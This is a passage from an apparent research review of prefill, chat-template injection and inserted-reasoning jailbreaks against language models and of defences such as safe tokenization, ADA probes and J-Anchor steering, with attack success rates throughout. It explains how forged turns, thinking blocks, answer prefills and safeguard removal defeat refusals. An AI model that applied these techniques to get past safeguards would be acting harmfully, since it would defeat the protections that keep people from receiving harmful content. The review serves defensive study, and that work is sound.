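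A service can therefore follow the standard advice and still let a document open or close a thinking block. Yang and colleagues propose a safer way to encode the conversation:

1. The software fills in the template with placeholders where the messages will go.
2. It replaces the control strings that the template wrote with their reserved numbers.
3. It encodes everything else, including the messages, with a copy of the tokenizer that has no entries for control strings.

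With this encoding, no message can produce a reserved token, whatever text it contains. Ordinary prompts produce the same tokens as before. Filters that delete or disguise the strings that spell reserved tokens also work, but they damage legitimate text, such as a programmer's question about a chat template. On 200 tasks involving text with such strings, models were right 59.9% of the time with the safer encoding, 2.2% with a filter that deleted the strings, and 8.5% with no defence. The score with no defence was low partly because a model that copies a real reserved token can end its own turn.

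### How much the real token adds

Both studies measured prompt injection, in which text inside a document or tool result diverts the model from its task. Zhan and colleagues used InjecAgent, a test in which an AI agent reads a tool result containing an attacker's instruction. In their main version, the tool result also imitates the start of a new turn. The attack succeeds if the agent calls the tool that the attacker named. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded over 400 cases in which that tool does direct harm.

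| Model | Imitated turn, real control tokens | Same characters, ordinary tokens | Instruction with plain-word labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8 | 75.3 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 39.7 | 51.6 |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5 | 11.1 | 0.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0 | 26.2 | 31.1 |

On three of the four models, encoding the control tokens' characters as ordinary tokens cut the success rate by about 60 percentage points. This encoding also makes the input longer, so Zhan and colleagues tested the effect of length separately by keeping the real control tokens and adding the same number of extra tokens elsewhere. This changed the success rate by less than two points.

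Qwen3-8B responded mainly to how the text looked. Turning off its thinking cut the success rate under ordinary encoding from 75.3% to 35.8%, so reasoning helped the attacker in this case, apparently by leading the model to interpret the text as the start of a new turn.

Yang and colleagues at first found a much smaller effect. Across five models, an imitated turn redirected the model 99.9% of the time with real control tokens and 92.8% with the safer encoding. But the same instruction with no imitation already worked 62.4% of the time, which left little room for the real tokens to increase the rate. The effect was larger when the system message told the model to treat the user's message as data. On Llama-3.1-8B, the plain instruction then worked 4.1% of the time, the imitated turn with real tokens 98.3%, and the imitated turn with the safer encoding 50.0%. Zhan and colleagues measured a similar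 drop from the safer encoding on the same model, so the two studies largely agree when the prompt includes some defence against the attack.

With safe encoding, an attacker can still use text that only looks like a boundary. Zhan and colleagues simulated an attacker who searches for substitute spellings that contain no reserved token. The best spellings came within 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points of the success rate without the defence. In tests by Yang and colleagues, safe encoding raised the average success rate of one attack, an imitated system message, from 46.9% to 68.0%.

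Neither study forged a thinking block to get past a refusal. *Bag of Tricks for Subverting Reasoning-Based Safety Guardrails* (Chen, Han and colleagues, October 2025) did, and it reported that template injection could push the attack success rate on the GPT-OSS models above 90% on five sets of harmful requests, both on local copies and through hosted services.

Safe encoding can protect a hosted service from its customers, and a user from the documents their model reads. People who run the weights themselves don't need template injection, and safe encoding can't stop them from using it, because they choose the tokenizer and can bypass it by giving the model token IDs directly. Yang and colleagues accept that no defence in the tokenizer can stop a caller who does this.

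### Inserted reasoning with and without an answer prefill

Some hosted services have also let customers write into the model's turn. In September 2026, Brůna and colleagues used this access to separate the effect of inserted reasoning from that of an answer prefill. They sent 100 AdvBench requests to each of three hosted models: the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash and two closed-weight models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

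The researchers planned 1,800 tests, with each request appearing under six conditions. The answer had no prefill, a fixed [compliant opening], or an opening that restated the request, and each of these three versions came with and without inserted reasoning. An older model with no safety training wrote a separate plan for each request to serve as the reasoning, and the researchers added a fixed closing sentence to discourage the target model from reasoning further.

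Brůna and colleagues put the plan in a real thinking block only on DeepSeek. The other two services did not let customers edit the reasoning, so the researchers put an imitation thinking block at the start of the answer. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Answer prefill | Inserted reasoning | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
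| None | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| None | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed opening | No | 19 | 78 | 1 |
| Fixed opening | Yes | 65 | 99 | 1 |
| Opening that restates the request | No | 56 | 83 | 1 |
| Opening that restates the request | Yes | 76 | 97 | 0 |

Inserted reasoning had no effect by itself, but it made both kinds of answer prefill more effective on DeepSeek and Gemini. The largest gain was on DeepSeek with the fixed opening, where the attack success rate rose from 19% to 65%. The rate on Claude Haiku 4.5 never exceeded 1%.

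That largest gain falls from 46 points to 27 if partial successes, which the ASR leaves out, are counted. These are answers that gave more than a sentence of harmful content before the model stopped itself. With the fixed opening alone, DeepSeek produced them for 22% of requests. Including them brings the rate to 41% without inserted reasoning and 68% with it. Much of the effect of the inserted reasoning was to keep the model from stopping partway through. Claude Haiku 4.5 also had a few partial successes, at most 8%.

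DeepSeek V4 Flash judged all the responses, including its own. One of the researchers rescored 100 of them by hand, all from DeepSeek with the fixed opening and inserted reasoning, and agreed with the model's score in 92 cases. Nobody checked its scores for the other two models, but errors at that rate would not explain most of the differences in the table.

Brůna and colleagues expected a model with an editable thinking block to resist answer prefills better, because it could reconsider before answering. They count DeepSeek's lower figures and its many partial successes as partial support. But DeepSeek and Gemini differ in far more than their thinking blocks, and in the one partial success the paper quotes, the model changes position in the answer, not in its reasoning.

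### Why the reasoning did nothing on its own

Brůna and colleagues attribute the difference between their inserted reasoning and their fixed answer opening to where the inserted text stops. The inserted reasoning ends with a complete sentence, which many different words can follow, including the start of a refusal, so the model can still refuse. The fixed answer opening breaks off in the middle of a phrase, and almost the only natural way to continue is to supply the content that the phrase introduces.

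The account is plausible but untested. It agrees with Vega and colleagues' 2023 results on Llama-2, where an opening that broke off mid-sentence worked far better than a short complete one. But in the successful conditions, unlike in the unsuccessful one, the added text is both unfinished and in the answer, so either difference could explain the result. A test would need the same reasoning cut off mid-sentence, and an answer opening that ends with a full stop. Brůna and colleagues also did not measure the model's next-token probabilities, and they leave the question to later work.

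Results from weaker models show that a sentence boundary can't be the whole explanation. When Peng and colleagues filled the entire thinking block with flawed reasoning and closed it, the 8B distilled R1 still answered about 30% of harmful requests unsafely, even after ordinary safety training. Finished reasoning gives the model a chance to refuse, but the model must also be likely to refuse at that point. DeepSeek V4 Flash apparently was likely to, since it refused all 100 requests when nobody interfered.

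The null result also seems to contradict the many studies in which a reasoning prefill worked. Most of the conflict comes from differences in method:

- *Where the reasoning stops.* Most other studies inserted only the beginning of some reasoning and let the model carry on from there. Brůna and colleagues inserted a finished plan and tried to prevent further reasoning, so their condition is closer to early closure with invented reasoning than to an ordinary reasoning prefill.
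- *What the judge scores.* Struppek and colleagues counted harmful text in the thinking block as a success even when the answer was a refusal. Brůna and colleagues removed the inserted reasoning before scoring, so a harmful plan followed by a refusal counted as a failure.
- *How many attempts the attacker gets.* Brůna and colleagues tried each request once per condition, against 115 times in FAR.AI's survey, so they could easily miss an attack that works only rarely.

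The content of the reasoning may matter too. A step-by-step plan assumes compliance without justifying it, whereas the prefill that nearly always worked on the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro contained an invented safety assessment. The 0% figure therefore applies to one style of finished reasoning on one open-weight model, and doesn't show that leaving the thinking block editable is safe.

### Whether a model notices text it did not write

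A model that could recognise inserted text might disregard it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, call this ability prefill awareness and measure it in two ways. *Detection* means that the model correctly identifies some of its earlier text as not its own when asked afterwards. *Resistance* means that it stops following the inserted text and returns to its usual answer.

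Harmful requests are a poor test of either, since a model may refuse to continue a text just because it is harmful. Wang and colleagues therefore asked about trivial preferences, such as whether the model prefers indie or big-budget video games. They started with 1,527 questions and kept those that a model answered the same way across all seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option into the reasoning, the start of the answer or an earlier turn.

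Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on their position, and never classified its own text as inserted. For insertions in the reasoning, its resistance rate was 48.6% and its balanced accuracy was 67.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on inserted texts and its accuracy on its own texts, so guessing would give 50%.

Detection and resistance often came apart. The next table shows how often Claude Opus 4.5 did one without the other, in percent of trials.

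| Position of the inserted text | Detected it but followed it | Resisted it without detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11 | 25 |
| Start of the answer | 28 | 12 |
| Earlier turn | 4 | 28 |

When the text was inserted at the start of the answer, the model often detected that it was foreign but followed it anyway. Detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (0.08) across all the models tested. Detection depended mostly on whether the text matched the model's own style, while resistance depended mostly on whether the text contradicted the model's usual preference.

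In a separate test of 14 models on ordinary conversations with one replaced turn, several could identify the replacement when asked. When they only had to continue the conversation, almost none mentioned it, except Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In the preference tests, warning models about possible prefills improved both detection and resistance, but it also led them to disown text they had written.

Some of the apparent awareness comes from accidental clues. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in another model's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence, and its answers changed once the researchers removed them. In a set of programming transcripts, Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. A model that does this will correctly flag much of the text it didn't write, even if it can't tell that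 text from its own.

Brůna and colleagues suggest that prefill awareness may help explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted their attacks. They can't distinguish this from the effect of ordinary safety training, because all the text they inserted was harmful. They also tested the model only through Anthropic's service, with its built-in protections on.

There is less evidence on open-weight models. *From Simulation to Enaction* (May 2026) argues that models recognise and react to their own generations after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. The prompt in its detection test included a warning that an attacker would omit. It told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its response, and asked it to look for signs of this.

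Someone with the weights can also remove the difference in style between inserted text and the model's own writing, which is the clue that detection relies on most. Wang and colleagues found that models detected inserted text less often when it imitated examples of their own writing. A tailored prefill also imitates the model's writing, which may partly explain why one worked on GPT-OSS-120B where generic text mostly failed.

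### Providers withdraw prefill

A provider can refuse to accept text in the model's turn instead of relying on the model's judgement. In 2025 Anthropic still taught customers to prefill, in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, but by April 2026 software makers were adapting to the feature's removal. Agno's release note *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) explains that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support prefill and that requests ending in a model turn had been failing, sometimes silently. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* says that such requests return an error with Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and tells developers to put instructions in the system prompt instead. Brůna and colleagues report that OpenAI's service ignores any model turn that a customer supplies and writes a new response.

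Anthropic has also removed the official equivalent of early closure. Customers could turn thinking off on Claude Opus 5 at most settings, but on Opus 5.5 it is always on, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*.

Anthropic checks whether the text before Claude's encrypted reasoning has been changed. The check applies to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on Opus 5.5 and several other models. On some of the newest models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it again. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the purpose is to stop competitors from extracting the reasoning to train their own models. Preventing jailbreaks is not the stated aim, but the check also makes it harder to place old reasoning in a new context.

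Withdrawing prefill works only if it covers every route to the model. Brůna and colleagues found that one provider had removed prefill from one interface while another still accepted it. They reported their findings to the affected companies in May 2026.

It also makes independent testing harder. Wang and colleagues could include only models whose services accepted prefills. Outsiders can no longer run such tests on the newest Claude models and have to rely on Anthropic's own figures. Anthropic still measures susceptibility to prefills before release, and reported a minor regression in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6.

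For an open-weight model, these policies apply only to the company that adopts them, because other hosts and local users can run the same weights without them.

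## October 2025 to November 2026: defences that act while the model is running

A company that hosts an open-weight model holds the weights, so instead of banning prefills it can read the model's internal activations during generation and stop or correct an answer partway through. Researchers have designed two such defences against prefilling: Any-Depth Alignment (ADA) in October 2025 and J-Anchor in November 2026. Neither changes the model's weights.

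### Reopening the model's turn

The chat template puts a few tokens called the assistant header just before each response. Safety training gives a model most of its practice at refusing right after these tokens. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that inserting the header again in the middle of a harmful answer often makes the model refuse to go on. ADA uses this in two ways, both of which check the answer at regular intervals:

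- *Rethinking.* The software makes a temporary copy of the text so far, adds the header and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If they contain a refusal, the software ends the answer there. If not, it discards the copy and the answer continues.
- *Probing.* The software adds the header but generates nothing. A simple linear classifier reads the model's hidden representation of one header token and estimates whether the text so far is harmful.

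The probe was trained on harmful and harmless answers, cut off at 500 tokens and sampled every 25 tokens. It classified more than 99.5% of held-out examples correctly. A probe on the last token of the answer did worse. Harmful and harmless cases overlapped right after the request and became easier to separate further into the answer, presumably because the harmful text is itself evidence.

To test ADA, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests and used the beginnings of its long answers as prefills. On AdvBench, a 25-token prefill cut undefended models' refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10%. The table shows the percentage of 500-token prefills that each defence caught on Gemma 2 9B. "Recovery examples" refers to the training method of Qi and colleagues.

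| Defence | AdvBench | StrongReject | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Recovery examples | 58.1 | 61.3 | 47.0 |
| Separate guard model (Granite Guardian) | 99.6 | 98.7 | 95.6 |
| ADA, rethinking | 90.8 | 93.6 | 79.2 |
| ADA, probing | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 |

The probe stayed close to 100% with prefills of up to 2,500 tokens, five times the length of its training examples. Recovery examples, which had stopped nearly all prefills of up to 40 tokens on Llama-2, stopped only about half of these longer ones. *J-Anchor* later found the same weakness on Llama 3.1 8B, where the ASR on StrongReject with recovery examples was 0.3% under a short prefill but 60.1% under a 500-token one. On Qwen3.5 4B, the ASR rose only from 0.3% to 6.7%, so the loss of protection under longer prefills varies by model.

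The ADA test may overstate how well the probe works. The same jailbroken GPT model wrote the harmful training examples and the test prefills, so the probe may have learned to recognise that model's style. Two other results suggest that this is not the main reason for the probe's performance. The probe cut the average success rate of four jailbreak prompt attacks on Gemma 2 9B from 76.5% to 2.0%, and in those attacks Gemma wrote the harmful text itself. In the *J-Anchor* tests, where an abliterated Gemma 3 model wrote the long prefills, the ASR with the probe never exceeded 11.2% under either of two judges.

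The probe's reported false alarm rate of 0.4% on XSTest counts only answers that the probe stopped. Gemma 2 9B refused 14.0% of the same harmless requests by itself, and the probe can't reduce those refusals because it can only stop answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested two reasoning models, the 7B distilled R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The probe worked on both, but rethinking was less reliable on the distilled R1. The prefills were harmful answers rather than harmful reasoning, and the header inserted on GPT-OSS-120B was the one that opens the final answer. The results therefore don't show how well ADA handles a reasoning prefill.

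### What fades during a prefill

*J-Anchor* measures two signals inside the model, one for refusal and one for harmfulness. It reads them with the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates how activations in a middle layer will affect the words the model writes. For layer ℓ, the lens uses the average effect of a small change in that layer's activation h on the final layer, at the same position t or a later one t′:

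J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t) ]

J-Anchor's developers chose words associated with refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and words associated with harm, such as "illegal" and "dangerous". The lens gave them the directions in each layer that make those words more likely. A signal's score is

z = (c − μ) / σ

where c measures how closely the current activation points in the chosen direction, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of c for 500 harmless prompts. A score of zero is therefore the harmless average.

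The next table gives average scores in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B for 572 short prefill attacks, of which 383 succeeded.

| Signal and outcome | Start of prefill | End of prefill | While the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, attack succeeded | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Refusal, attack failed | 2.16 | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Harmfulness, attack succeeded | 1.55 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| Harmfulness, attack failed | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.80 |

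In successful attacks, the refusal signal faded much more than the harmfulness signal. At the end of the prefill, the refusal signal in this layer was still 0.72 standard deviations above the harmless baseline, although *J-Anchor* describes it as having reached the baseline by then. It came close only once the model was writing freely. The harmfulness signal stayed well above the baseline throughout, so the model continued to encode the harm while it complied.

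Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, narrowed down where in the response refusal fails in small chat models. A prefill can't affect how the model represents the request, because the model processes the request first. Kwon therefore added the harmfulness signal back at different points in the response. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, adding it to the first half restored refusal in 42% of cases, about the same as adding it throughout (41%). Adding it to the second half restored refusal in only 6%, even at double strength.

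Kwon also tested a base model with no safety training. Blocking its attention to the prefill early in the response cut harmful continuations from 64% to 25%. Prefills therefore seem to work mainly because models tend to continue a text, and the fading refusal signal may be partly a result of compliance rather than its cause.

### Restoring the refusal signal

J-Anchor uses the state of the model before the prefill as a reference point:

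1. The software records the refusal and harmfulness scores at the assistant header, before the model processes the prefill.
2. It takes the higher of the two scores in each of three selected layers and averages them. If the average is 0.75 or less, it leaves the request alone. This step is the gate.
3. For requests that pass the gate, it sets a target for the refusal score: target = ρ × max(refusal at header, harmfulness at header). The multiplier ρ is 2 or 3, depending on the model.
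4. At each token of the prefill, it compares the current refusal score with the target and makes up any shortfall by changing the activations.
5. While the model writes, it does the same, but only when refusal has dropped below its score at the header.

The correction to an activation h along a refusal direction u is

h ← h + ‖h‖ · σ · max(0, target − z) · u

where ‖h‖ is the size of the activation. In practice each layer has several refusal directions, and the software corrects each one separately.

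Suppose the header scores are 2.0 for refusal and 2.5 for harmfulness, and ρ is 3. The target is then 7.5. If the prefill has reduced the refusal score to 0.7, the software adds 6.8. The target is 3.75 times the original refusal score, although J-Anchor's developers call the adjustment restoration.

When the developers left the harmfulness score out of the target on Qwen3.5 4B, the ASR on StrongReject under a 500-token prefill rose from 0.0% to 20.8%. The direction of the correction usually mattered too. On Llama 3.1 8B, random directions left the ASR at 49.5% under a short prefill, compared with 1.0% for the refusal directions. On Gemma 4, however, random directions reduced it to 0.3%, so almost any disturbance may break the attack on that model. Kwon found something similar on Qwen2.5 1.5B, where inserting activations from *harmless* requests at the start of the response restored refusal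 every time.

### Attack success, over-refusal and mathematics

The table compares J-Anchor with ADA's probe on StrongReject. All values are ASRs in percent, as measured by J-Anchor's developers.

| Model | Short prefill, no defence | Short, J-Anchor | Short, ADA probe | 500 tokens, no defence | 500 tokens, J-Anchor | 500 tokens, ADA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 90.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
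| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.7 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 92.3 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 77.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 91.7 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.7 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 90.7 | 11.5 | 0.0 |

Both defences stopped most attacks. J-Anchor did better on Gemma 4, and the probe did better on Qwen3 8B.

Their over-refusal rates depend heavily on the judge. The next table shows the percentage of XSTest's harmless requests that each system refused, first according to WildGuard, the main judge, and then according to DeepSeek V4 Flash.

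| Model | No defence | J-Anchor | ADA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.6 / 6.8 | 7.6 / 7.2 | 8.4 / 6.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 12.0 / 9.2 | 16.0 / 15.6 | 60.4 / 12.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 6.0 / 4.4 | 6.4 / 6.8 | 40.8 / 4.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.0 / 2.8 | 5.6 / 5.2 | 21.2 / 3.2 |

The ADA probe caused severe over-refusal on three of the four models according to WildGuard, but less than J-Anchor on all four according to DeepSeek V4 Flash. *J-Anchor*'s claim to preserve helpful behaviour holds fairly well under both judges, but the method's advantage over ADA depends on the judge.

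J-Anchor changed accuracy by no more than three points on 100 problems each from GSM8K and MATH500, two mathematics tests, when DeepSeek V4 Flash marked the answers. The ADA probe lowered Qwen3.5 4B's accuracy on MATH500 by 12 points. J-Anchor did well because its gate normally keeps the correction from being applied to mathematics problems. Without the gate, Qwen3.5 4B's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 87% to 43%. The correction can therefore seriously damage reasoning, and a legitimate question about a dangerous subject might trigger it and get a worse answer. The over-refusal tests would not detect this, because they record only whether the model refuses.

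Disguised requests can also get past the gate. J-Anchor's developers tested it against a 500-token prefill combined with Crescendo, an attack that approaches a harmful subject gradually over a conversation. The gate activated in 84 of 100 conversations, and only one of those ended in a harmful response. It never activated in the other 16, and 13 of those ended in a harmful response.

### Models that reason before answering

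J-Anchor was tested with thinking switched off for both Qwen models, so its effect on reasoning prefills has not been measured. The mathematics scores also come from models answering without a thinking block.

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence on how refusal signals behave during reasoning. They trained a probe to predict refusal and ran it across the reasoning that models wrote in response to harmful requests. In poorly aligned models, including the 7B and 8B distilled R1 models, the refusal score stayed high throughout the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the tokens that close the thinking block. Qwen3's thinking models showed little or no drop. Closing the block early made the drop smaller and refusals more common, which fits the results of *SAFECHAIN*.

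The high score during the reasoning may not mean that the models intended to refuse. The probe was trained on refusals of AdvBench requests and ordinary answers to everyday ones, so it could be responding partly to the harmful subject. If so, the models may have recognised harm without being about to refuse, much like Llama 3.1 under a prefill. Yin and colleagues studied reasoning that the models wrote themselves, so their results don't show what happens when an attacker writes it. J-Anchor would have to sustain the refusal signal through a long thinking block and past its closing marker without disrupting the reasoning.

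SafeThink, the method in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, does act inside the thinking block. A separate safety model scores each step of the reasoning, and when the score is too low, SafeThink inserts "Wait, think safely". For R1-Onevision, a model that reasons about images and text, this cut the ASR on one set of jailbreak prompts from 69.1% to 5.7%. In these tests, too, the model wrote the start of its own reasoning.

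### Which defences an attacker can remove

All of these methods depend on the software that runs the model, which the local user controls. The table compares them with defences that developers build in through training.

| Defence | How a local user can defeat it | Where it can still help |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model, probe or activation steering | Run the weights without it | Hosted copies whose operator keeps it on |
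| Training to refuse after a harmful opening | Fine-tune the model, edit its weights or download an altered copy | Hosted copies, and local users who have only the original weights |
| Leaving dangerous material out of pre-training | Train the model on the missing material | Any copy without that further training |

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ADA cannot guarantee safety when the user controls the model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) applies the same reasoning to all controls on a model's inputs and outputs.

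A host has good reasons to use them anyway. ADA's probe adds about 25 milliseconds per check, compared with nearly 500 for a guard model reading a 10,000-token response. A host can also check only the request, so that a prefill can't influence the result. But the check still has to recognise the harm. Kwon's probe gave an average score of 0.97 to harmful requests worded like its training data, but only 0.49 to unsafe requests with different wording.

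Trained behaviour is part of the weights, so it reaches every host and user who downloads the original model. It can also resist long prefills. In the *J-Anchor* tests, Circuit Breakers, a training method that disrupts harmful internal states, kept the StrongReject ASR with a 500-token prefill to 3.2% on Llama 3.1 8B and 4.2% on Qwen3.5 4B. RECAP's training against flawed reasoning would also reach everyone who downloads the trained weights.

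However, later fine-tuning can undo such training, even when the data is harmless. Zhang and colleagues took a Gemma 2 9B model trained on recovery examples and fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions. After 50 steps, its refusal rate under a 100-token prefill had fallen from 90% to 10%, so a developer adapting a model for a product could remove the protection without noticing. ADA's probe still caught more than 99% of these prefills after 1,000 steps. It was less effective against AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak prompt attack, whose ASR rose from 2% to 44%.

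Deliberate tampering is harder to resist. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts the best result confirmed by outside testers at only several hundred steps. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning remained vulnerable to prefilling and abliteration.

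Xie and colleagues found the reverse problem in Llama 3 8B. Training on recovery examples had reduced the model's ASR under prefilling to 3.0%, but the ASR was 77.7% when they removed its internal refusal direction. Their method, DeepRefusal, randomly removes this direction during training so that the model learns to refuse without it. This lowered the ASR to 0.4% under prefilling and 0.2% under removal. On Llama-2 7B, removal still succeeded 36.9% of the time against DeepRefusal, and the tests did not cover fine-tuning attacks. DeepRefusal also raised Llama 3's over-refusal rate to 28.5%, compared with 20.0% for recovery examples alone.

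Trained defences could still stop people who can't alter weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. But these users can download a model that someone else has altered. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 12,360 Hugging Face repositories associated with removing safeguards, including 3,471 original uncensored models. It also found 1,643 GitHub applications that include, recommend or default to such a model. Training against prefills is therefore most useful on hosted copies, where customers can't swap the weights, and on new models before altered versions appear.

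A developer can also limit what the model knows, because a prefill that bypasses a refusal still can't draw out knowledge the model never learned. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers removed text about biological hazards from the pre-training data. The resulting model was over ten times as resistant to learning the material through fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after pre-training. Filtering the data is harder for subjects such as programming, where harmful and legitimate uses draw on much of the same knowledge. Another option is to confine selected abilities to separate modules and withhold those modules at release, but according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), researchers have demonstrated this only at small scale.
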